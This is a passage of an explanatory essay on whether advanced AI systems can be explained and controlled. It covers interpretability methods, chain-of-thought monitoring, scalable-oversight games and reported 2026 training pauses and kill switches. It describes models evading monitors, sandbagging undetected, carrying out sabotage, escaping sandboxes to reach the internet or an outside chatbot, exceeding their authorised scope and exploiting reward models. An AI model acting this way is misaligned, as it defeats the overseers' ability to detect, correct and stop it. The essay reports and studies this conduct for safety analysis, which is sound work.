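Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They searched in four stages:

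1. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. Disagreements between them were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late.
2. In each position, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with some that it rejected. Each position along the way produces a list of numbers in a given layer, and a concept is a set of weights for those numbers. They looked for the smallest weights that gave the preferred continuation a higher score than the rejected ones at every step. For example, if the numbers were (2, 5, 1) in the preferred continuation and (2, 3, 4) in a rejected one, a concept could ignore everything except the second number.
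3. They tested whether the concept was teachable. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived.

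The search covered two late layers where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that grandmasters' games lacked. In one layer, the activity from a sample of AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. In the other, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in the teaching experiment. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. They received no name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

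| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the numbers are too small to support a stronger claim. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the results above imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the size of the gain is much less certain.

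The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. When the student was a network, Schut and colleagues also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less from them. No grandmaster studied random positions, so the players may have learned to look for strange, quiet moves in general rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players of this standard, who look for such moves all the time.

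One of the puzzles shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which drew a black pawn forward, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same trade would have left White losing.

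A club player could follow that explanation of a single decision, but it is much harder to say what this puzzle has in common with the others that illustrate the same concept. Schut and colleagues concede that the link isn't obvious and that their descriptions may not capture it. The grandmasters seem to have become better at using a pattern that nobody can reliably put into words. That is a kind of understanding, but the hospital couldn't use it to answer a complaint.

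Chess also makes teaching unusually easy. AlphaZero can generate as many examples as needed, and its moves are strong enough to serve as correct answers. A hospital has no comparable standard for judging its bookings, and its night manager doesn't have the expertise in them that a world champion has in chess.

### How much of a language model anyone has explained

Researchers can check an explanation of how a language model computed an answer even when they don't know the best answer themselves. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced circuit tracing, a method meant to explain how a model responds to a single prompt. They train a second set of units to imitate part of the network, with only a few active at a time so that each is easier to interpret. They draw a graph of how the active units influence one another and the output, and test it by suppressing the corresponding activity in the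 original network.

Researchers traced how a model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

Researchers using circuit tracing got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is not the same as explaining a quarter of the model's behaviour, because they chose the prompts and judged for themselves which accounts were satisfying, and because even a successful graph covers only part of the calculation.

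*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, a more recent method that looks for concepts a model could put into words. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much a slight change to each number at one point in a calculation changes each number at the end. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over a thousand texts to find which words a given pattern of activity generally makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. For any point in a new text, the lens gives a ranked list of these words.

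In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. They also asked the model to think of a sport. Before it answered, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said "rugby".

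Gurnee and colleagues call the activity that the lens can express in a few words the *J-space*. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. To test whether this small part mattered, they divided the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6% or 7% of its variation, and the rest. They then used each part to try to change which item the model named. Using the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

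The experiment concerned what the model reports, and much of the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the J-space, so the result doesn't explain most of the model from a tenth of its activity. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, although it did worse at more complex reasoning. In another test, the model read a passage set in the past. When Gurnee and colleagues asked when the events took place, "past" appeared in the lens. When they asked only for the next word, "past" never appeared, but the model still chose a word in the right tense, so it was using the information in a form that the lens couldn't show.

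The lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise.

Even so, Gurnee and colleagues found things that would matter to an auditor. In a model that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". They also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about its principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They then tested it, without interruptions, on reporting the work of an agent that had invented a software bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the patterns for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but didn't change the original model's score. On a second test, of hidden instructions to deceive users, the removal reversed only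 part of the improvement. These results are good evidence that the words in the lens correspond to something that affects behaviour, but they don't show how much of the model remains unexplained.

### Whether written reasoning is still a usable account

Most people who monitor language models read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers or acts, often called its chain of thought, rather than using a lens or a graph. The addition example and the experiment by Turpin and colleagues both show that a model's account of itself can be false. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, from several AI companies and research institutes, argued that the text is still worth monitoring. On a hard task, a model may have to write down intermediate results because it can't do the whole calculation in one pass, much as a person needs paper for long division. In that case, the steps it depends on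 will appear in the text.

They also warned that this safeguard was fragile. A model that developers penalise for writing about bad intentions may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Future models might also do more of their reasoning in numbers that never become words. According to Gizmodo, Jakub Pachocki was one of several OpenAI researchers who put their names to the warning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Korbak and colleagues feared a change in this direction, and the system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, calls the change "a substantial decrease". Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly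 on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

Some findings are more reassuring. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which people instructed the model to evade. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that a model has to write things down when a task is hard. But the same task may be easy for a more capable model, which could do it without writing anything useful to a monitor.

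OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, if the flags came partly from reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could have occurred because Astra revealed less in what it wrote. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

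Astra's design alarmed some safety experts for a separate reason. It uses looped Transformers, in which the same layers process the text repeatedly, so the model can do more calculation before it produces a word. According to Fortune (2026), these experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read how models reason. They did not necessarily think that it made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow.

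Written reasoning is therefore still useful for catching some problems, but it has become less dependable. A monitor needs only a sign of trouble, such as a note that the scheduler should avoid showing the surgeon's doubts to the manager, while a patient who asks why she lost her slot needs the actual reason. The same text may alert the monitor without adequately explaining the decision to the patient, and the absence of a warning doesn't show that nothing is wrong.

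### Proofs that computers can check before people understand them

In mathematics, people can sometimes confirm that a machine's answer is right without understanding it. A proof assistant such as Lean requires mathematicians to write every definition and step of a proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. Anyone who trusts that program can accept the proof, provided the formal statement means what they think it means.

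In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used computers to settle whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825. A computer checked the proof, which took up about 200 terabytes, but the proof gives a reader no general reason why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825.

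Learned systems now produce research proofs, and these need not be long or disorganized. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, describing each as a solution to a long-standing problem or substantial progress on one. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra found the solutions using text that would have cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and afterwards the model wrote formal versions.

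Specialists spent the following days reading the nearly 250 pages. According to Scientific American, they found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although the company had said that no one had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Checking the proofs in Lean could not have revealed this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where its ideas came from. The specialists could recognise the ideas because they understood the arguments and knew what other mathematicians had tried.

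Without a formal proof, even checking whether a result is correct depends on expert readers. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

Even with a formal proof, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in plain English. Understanding the proof requires more than this check. A mathematician who understands a proof can usually say which step overcomes the main difficulty, what would go wrong if an assumption were dropped, and whether the method might solve another problem.

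People often develop this kind of understanding while trying to solve a problem themselves, and fast machine proofs may interrupt that process. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it. Tao fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas in response. Mathematicians could then get checked results faster but learn less from one another.

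A checked result is enough for some purposes. For example, the night manager can rely on a proven booking filter without following the proof. But a proof requires a formal statement of what is to be proven, and nobody has one for what makes a good day's surgery.

### Using AI systems to explain AI systems

If explaining a model takes more work than people can do, another model could do it. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short description of what activated each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. A second copy of GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activity on various texts, and the researchers compared its predictions with the real activity. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

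This test compares GPT-4's description with the neuron, so nobody has to trust the description, but the comparison has to be the right one. Jing Huang and colleagues retested descriptions from this method later in 2023. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and the researchers found little evidence that the neurons affected the model's behaviour in the way the descriptions implied. Automatic scoring also has the weakness that Heap and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders, where networks with random parameters scored about as well as trained ones.

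Newer methods produce free text about what a model is representing at a given moment. Some train one model to answer questions about another's activity. Others train a model to describe a pattern of activity in words so that a second model can reconstruct the pattern from the description. Gurnee and colleagues point out that such methods can express ideas that their own single-word lens can't, but may also produce claims that have no basis in the activity.

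A description can be false and still allow good reconstruction. Suppose the describing model writes "the scheduler is concerned about the patient's recovery" whenever the scheduler is counting free beds. If it does so consistently, the second model can learn to reconstruct the right activity from that sentence. The score would be excellent, but the manager would believe something false about the scheduler.

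AI explainers just move the problem to trusting the explainer unless people can test the explanations without them. If an explainer attributes the hip patient's move to a shortage of beds, the manager can raise the forecast and see what happens. The test gives the same result whether or not the explainer is honest or more capable than she is. A proof assistant gives a mathematician the same advantage.

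She has to trust the explainer much more if it says that moving the patient is the best way to reduce deaths over the next year, because a quick test can't settle that. An explainer can also mislead her without saying anything false, for example by mentioning the bed shortage and leaving out a rule that puts hip patients last. A second explainer might notice the omission, but two models from the same developer may have learned the same mistakes. If the explainer is as capable as the scheduler, the hospital also has to ask what the explainer was trained to do, and it may not be able to answer that any better than it can for the scheduler.

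AI explainers are most useful for suggesting what to test. People can then spend their time running those tests instead of examining billions of parameters. How much this helps depends on how many important claims lead to tests people can carry out and understand.

### What researchers expect

Optimists think that people can learn to understand much of what advanced systems have learned. Schut and colleagues want people to learn from AI systems as well as use them to solve problems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that concepts beyond human understanding matter little to a system's behaviour. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems with models by 2027. This is easier than fully understanding the models, just as a doctor can detect many diseases without knowing how the whole body works.

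Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is among the best-known pragmatists. In December 2025 he and his colleagues explained why they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now prefer working on specific safety problems and judging methods by measurable progress. OpenAI also takes a pragmatic approach by trying to keep its models' written reasoning readable while it looks for other ways to audit them.

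Yampolskiy holds that some decisions of a superintelligent system could never have an explanation that is both accurate and comprehensible. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more practical case for pessimism in 2025, arguing that mechanistic interpretability had delivered little after years of work and that complex systems may not reduce to mechanisms simple enough for people to grasp.

The evidence so far fits the pragmatists best. Researchers have found useful explanations of particular decisions and taught experts a few patterns, but they haven't shown that these successes amount to understanding any large model. This doesn't establish Yampolskiy's stronger claim. The grandmasters had only a few hours' worth of puzzles and couldn't try their own moves against AlphaZero to see its replies, which Schut and colleagues suggest might teach players more.

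Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, worries instead that developers will choose designs whose reasoning people can't read when they could choose readable ones. According to Fortune, he told Pachocki that other companies might go further than OpenAI even if OpenAI stopped where it was, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning monitorable. Such a standard would have to hold even when a less readable design performs better, because companies would then have the most reason to abandon the standard.

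## Keeping control as capability grows

Even if developers keep their systems' reasoning readable, somebody has to read it in time, recognise a problem and be able to act on it. All this gets harder if a more capable system works faster, does more at once, makes choices its overseers can't judge, or becomes so useful that switching it off would do too much damage.

### Speed, volume, judgement and dependence

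Speed matters most when the harm is done before anyone can respond. If the theatre scheduler wrongly postpones an operation by a week, the night manager can ring the patient in the morning and reverse the change, but a correction in the morning is useless if the scheduler gives away the last emergency theatre two minutes before an ambulance arrives.

There can be too many actions for a reviewer to check, even when each one is slow and easy to reverse. Suppose a group of hospitals runs agents that together take 1,000 actions a minute, and a reviewer checks two a minute, or 0.2%. If she picks at random and one action in 100 is harmful, she finds a harmful one every 50 minutes on average, and in that time the agents take about 500 harmful actions. Checking every action would take 500 reviewers.

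More capable agents may also make fewer mistakes, but this helps the reviewer less if the agents also take more actions. If they become ten times as reliable but take ten times as many actions, they still take ten harmful actions a minute. The reviewer, who still checks two actions a minute, now finds a harmful one only every 500 minutes on average.

As the system's judgement improves, the manager may also stop trusting her own. If she has overruled the scheduler ten times and been wrong nine times, she has good reason to stop overruling it, even in cases where she is right.

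Dependence on the scheduler makes intervention more disruptive, even if the scheduler does nothing to make itself indispensable. If it has drawn up every list for three years and the clerks who used to do it by hand have left, stopping it would mean cancelling the next day's surgery, so the manager will tolerate far more problems before she stops it.

### When the overseer is less capable than the system

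One response is to have AI systems oversee other AI systems, but the most trustworthy system available may be weaker than the one it watches. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this gap matters by having language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard".

They rated the players with Elo scores, which chess federations use to rank players. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard should win with probability

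1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard rated equal to Houdini wins half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. Each model received separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

| Game | The Guard's task | What higher general ability did | Estimated success across a 400-point general gap |
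|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one secret killer among them | Helped both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Helped judges but not debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | Helped attackers a lot, Guards very little | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping, in a story narrated by a third model | Helped Guards but not escapers | 9.4% |

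The debate figure looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Debate results also depended on the questions. More capable judges did better on three of the four question sets, but their results on the fourth were mostly flat.

The last column is based on the best use of *nested oversight*, not on a single contest between a weak Guard and a strong Houdini. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

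Nesting helps only when the task favours the overseer to begin with. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and Guards beat equally capable Houdinis 10 times in 11. A Guard would then beat a Houdini 400 points stronger half the time. Splitting that gap into two steps of 200 points raises the overall chance of success to 58%, because each step succeeds 76% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but the overall chance is only 52%. If equally capable Guards and Houdinis instead win equally often, a single step of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, and splitting it into two lowers the overall chance to 6%.

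These percentages are a poor forecast for real work. The researchers told the models to cheat, and a model that acts out an escape in a story may be unable to carry out a real one. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers did not do much better than 50% against the weakest Guards, so the 10% estimate probably comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the models tested. More capable attackers were better at writing backdoors that worked, but no better at hiding them. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a dishonest model that a Guard wrongly approves would become the next Guard. But real overseers can run tests, read logs and restrict what a system may do, which most of the games didn't allow.

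The differences between games are more useful than the percentages. An organisation that can choose how to oversee a system should prefer a task where overseers start with an advantage and benefit more from greater ability than the system does.

### People reviewing code written by AI

A more recent study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), examined oversight in ordinary work, where nobody had told the AI to cheat. It covered 802 developers at a medium-sized software company and 196,212 of their pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which other people normally review before someone merges it into the main version. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

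The company reached its target in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests had its label for AI-written changes. Total volume had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5 times.

| | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
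| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The volume of changes tripled, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of such changes grew about ninefold, even though people did more reviewing in total than before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which roughly doubled per reviewer.

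The merge rate stayed roughly flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who submitted an AI-written change were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same part of the code than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable because a lot of obviously broken code would have led to more reversals.

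Stable merge and reversal rates don't show that reviewing less was harmless. If reviewers approve more readily, the merge rate can stay steady even as the code gets worse. The reversal rate depends on how many changes are faulty and how many of those faults people notice. If 2% of changes are faulty and people notice half of them, 1% get reversed. If 4% are faulty and people notice only a quarter, the reversal rate is still 1%. Neither rate captures a security hole that nobody has found or code that will be hard to change in three years.

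Developers also chose when to start using AI, and the company was unusually keen on it and paid for unlimited use, so other firms may have a different experience. The study shows how an organisation can meet its chosen goal while people look at a shrinking share of the work, a decline that can't be seen in the number of merged changes. The company's managers could still reintroduce compulsory human review, so the study doesn't show that they lost control of their code.

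### What developers stopped in 2026

AI developers faced a harder version of this problem in 2026. In August, OpenAI slowed its own training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks.

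Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese outlet Yicai, that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training rewards good results. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It also expanded automatic monitoring intended to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

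In September a research model found a gap in its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. People knew about the problem and could stop the run, but they took far too long to do it. Agents taking 1,000 actions a minute would have taken 150,000 in that time.

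OpenAI then paused training and other tool-using work on its most capable models, and resumed training and internal use 11 days later, on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of the tests it ran during the pause. Teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

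Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had themselves found several weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

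In November the company announced a faster way to stop research models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks that number with a central service before producing output. Once somebody cancels a job, the software refuses its requests, so stopping it doesn't depend on the job's own code obeying a command. If the central service fails, all research output stops. In *Control Room*, named after the system, OpenAI promises to halt output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

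At 1,000 actions a minute, 35 seconds allows fewer than 600 actions, a great improvement on 150,000. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system decides to stop the job, and much of September's delay came before that decision. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also points out that OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system.

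OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Exame also cites Axios interviews in which OpenAI and Anthropic employees said that some unreleased models were both more capable and harder to control, and that some of these might never be released.

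On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay, moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new leading model to help build later ones, though its head, Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

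StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week pause is substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. It concedes that the company's stock-market prospectus had mentioned a delay, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk.

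By early December 2026, both companies had shown that they could interrupt their own training. But the known pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue, so the pauses are weaker evidence that either would stop for a year if a rival kept training.

### Training and deployment need different controls

A pause in training prevents or delays future models but does not affect models already in use. If the theatre scheduler's supplier stopped training, the scheduler would keep booking operations.

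Most users of the leading commercial models reach them through the developer's servers, so the developer can withdraw a model. OpenAI told reporters that it already had systems for doing this, which is why it built Control Room for research first. A developer can't withdraw a model that anyone can download in the same way, because the downloaded copies don't depend on its servers.

| What the developer wants to stop | What it can do | What remains afterwards |
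|---|---|---|
| A training run | Refuse it computing power or model output | Anything its agents have already done, and all earlier models |
| A model on its own servers | Withdraw it | Anything the model has already done, and customers who relied on it |
| A copy on someone else's computers | Ask the owner to stop | The copy, if the owner refuses |

The table also shows why escape from a research environment is so serious. Control Room works because the agent needs OpenAI's software to produce each new piece of output. A copy running elsewhere could produce output without Control Room's approval.

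The supplier and the hospital also share control over deployment. The supplier can withdraw the scheduler, but only the hospital can arrange surgery without it or cancel its database account. If the supplier withdrew the scheduler at three in the morning, it could regain control of its model but leave the hospital with much less control over the day's operations.

### Can anyone control a superintelligence?

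Aguirre, whose five properties of meaningful control came up earlier, thinks these measures would fail against a superintelligence. The executive summary of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* gives three arguments. People could neither understand nor predict such a system. It would be far faster than they are and handle far more information. And it would have its own goals and every incentive to improve itself, so that "we will grant power to it, or it will take it".

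The best reply to the argument from unpredictability is to limit the system's permissions. The hospital's booking filter, for example, works whatever the scheduler proposes. Greater ability might not help the scheduler get past the filter, and would not help if the filter had no flaws. Similarly, as Engels and colleagues point out, two superintelligent players would always draw at noughts and crosses, because neither can improve on perfect play.

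However, real barriers have flaws, and OpenAI's agents found new flaws in software that many companies use. A system can also do harm through permitted actions. Even if the scheduler can only give advice, it may give bad advice that a surgeon follows. Limited permissions are most convincing as a safeguard for a narrow job with clear rules. They protect much less against a system whose job is to run a company or advise a government.

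When a system acts too fast for people to review everything it does, the natural solution is delegated oversight, in which automatic monitors check its actions and pass suspicious ones to people. In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research studied a version in which a weaker, trusted model scores how suspicious a stronger, untrusted model's work is, and people check the most suspicious cases. Suppose one of the hospital agents' 1,000 actions each minute is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. It produces about 11 flags a minute. The reviewer can still check only two actions a minute, but she now finds about 17% of the harmful ones instead of 0.2%. If the monitor flagged only 0.1% of harmless actions, it would produce about two flags a minute, and she would find nearly 90% of the harmful actions.

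That is a very large improvement, and it doesn't require extra reviewers or require her to work at the agents' speed. But it depends on the monitor staying accurate. A system that learned what the monitor looks for could avoid it, and a monitor built on a similar model might cooperate with the system. The results of Engels and colleagues suggest that a monitor far weaker than the system may miss most attempts, at least on tasks that don't favour the overseer. People can also rate-limit the agents, but the agents would then lose much of their usefulness.

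The third argument depends partly on people's choices. Goals don't by themselves lead to resistance, as Thorstad argued, and people can decide how much power to grant and how quickly. Slower deployment gives them time to find failures while a system still has a small role. Engels and colleagues give a formula that shows what the pace is worth. If each round of oversight has a chance *p* of failing permanently, and the rounds are τ apart, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half is

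τ × log(½) / log(1 − *p*)

With a 1% chance of failure per round, this comes to about 69 rounds. That is less than 12 years if a new generation of models arrives every two months, or about 69 years if one arrives every year. Slower development could also reduce the 1% chance if developers used the extra time to improve their safeguards.

People who want to slow AI development disagree about how long the slowdown would need to last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable but thinks that the right choices could make the risks very small. He wants American law to require outside evaluators and to limit how fast AI can improve AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that very low risk would take many years of slowdown. He argues that this probably requires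 an international agreement, since the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

Aguirre is more hopeful about controlling AI development than about controlling the AI it produces. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, which he considers enforceable because only a few companies make the specialised chips. He also favours "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it doesn't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, so he would accept a superhuman theatre scheduler that could do nothing else.

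So the replies don't refute Aguirre's claim about a fully autonomous superintelligence. Their strongest case is that people can keep control of systems that outperform them at particular jobs, which he mostly accepts. Nobody has shown that the same methods would control a system that surpasses people at everything, including finding flaws in those methods. Aguirre hasn't proved that the methods would fail either, since people may be able to limit the effects of actions they can't predict.

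### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any system escaping or refusing an order. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in 2025. Chin and colleagues summarise it as a gradual loss of control over human civilisation, in which the incentives facing the economy, culture and states lead each of them away from what people want.

The argument starts from the fact that these institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI does most of the work, that influence shrinks. A government that gets its revenue mainly from automated companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or content, much as some oil-funded governments depend little on taxpayers. The changes can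 reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich through automation can also influence laws and public opinion.

People can lose control of an AI system gradually, without any step looking like a mistake. Suppose a hospital shortens its waits by adopting an AI scheduler, and its competitors do the same. Soon the scheduler negotiates with other hospitals' agents and decides which staff to hire. The board can still reject any plan, but it relies on another AI system to explain the alternatives and has nobody who could carry them out.

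There are good reasons to doubt that this has to end badly. People have long depended on others without becoming powerless. Hardly anyone in a city could grow enough food to live on, but consumers can change shops, inspectors can close a dirty kitchen, and voters can replace the government that employs the inspectors. Delegated oversight could work similarly if the people affected could choose between independent AI auditors and dismiss a bad one. Limited permissions could reserve decisions such as hiring, policing and the use of public money for people who have to answer for them. A gradual change also leaves more time for correction than a sudden escape.

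Competition is the main difficulty for all three replies. A hospital that keeps spare clerks and lets people make the important decisions may be slower and more expensive than its rivals every year, yet need those clerks only once a decade. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring disempowerment, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's own. The hospital could, for example, have staff draw up a real day's list without the scheduler every few months. A regulator could require every hospital to do the same, so that none would lose business by keeping the ability to work without the scheduler.

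## How to tell that a system has become unexplainable or uncontrollable

People often call a system uncontrollable or unexplainable on evidence that supports only a much weaker claim. For example, if the hospital's staff try to draw up a day's list without the scheduler and fail, they have learned that the hospital depends on the scheduler, but someone may still be able to control it.

### What would prove each claim

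The scheduler is explainable if at least one good enough explanation exists for a particular person, question and standard, so a single example is enough to prove it. Calling the scheduler unexplainable means claiming that no such explanation exists.

Claims of control usually cover many situations. For example, "The night manager can always stop the scheduler" covers every night, so one failure disproves it. But that failure doesn't prove the scheduler is uncontrollable, because some change might still make it stop reliably.

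| Claim | What would prove it | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can explain the system | One good enough explanation | A proof that none exists |
| Nobody can explain the system | A proof that none exists | One good enough explanation |
| People can stop it in every situation | A proof that covers every situation | One failure |
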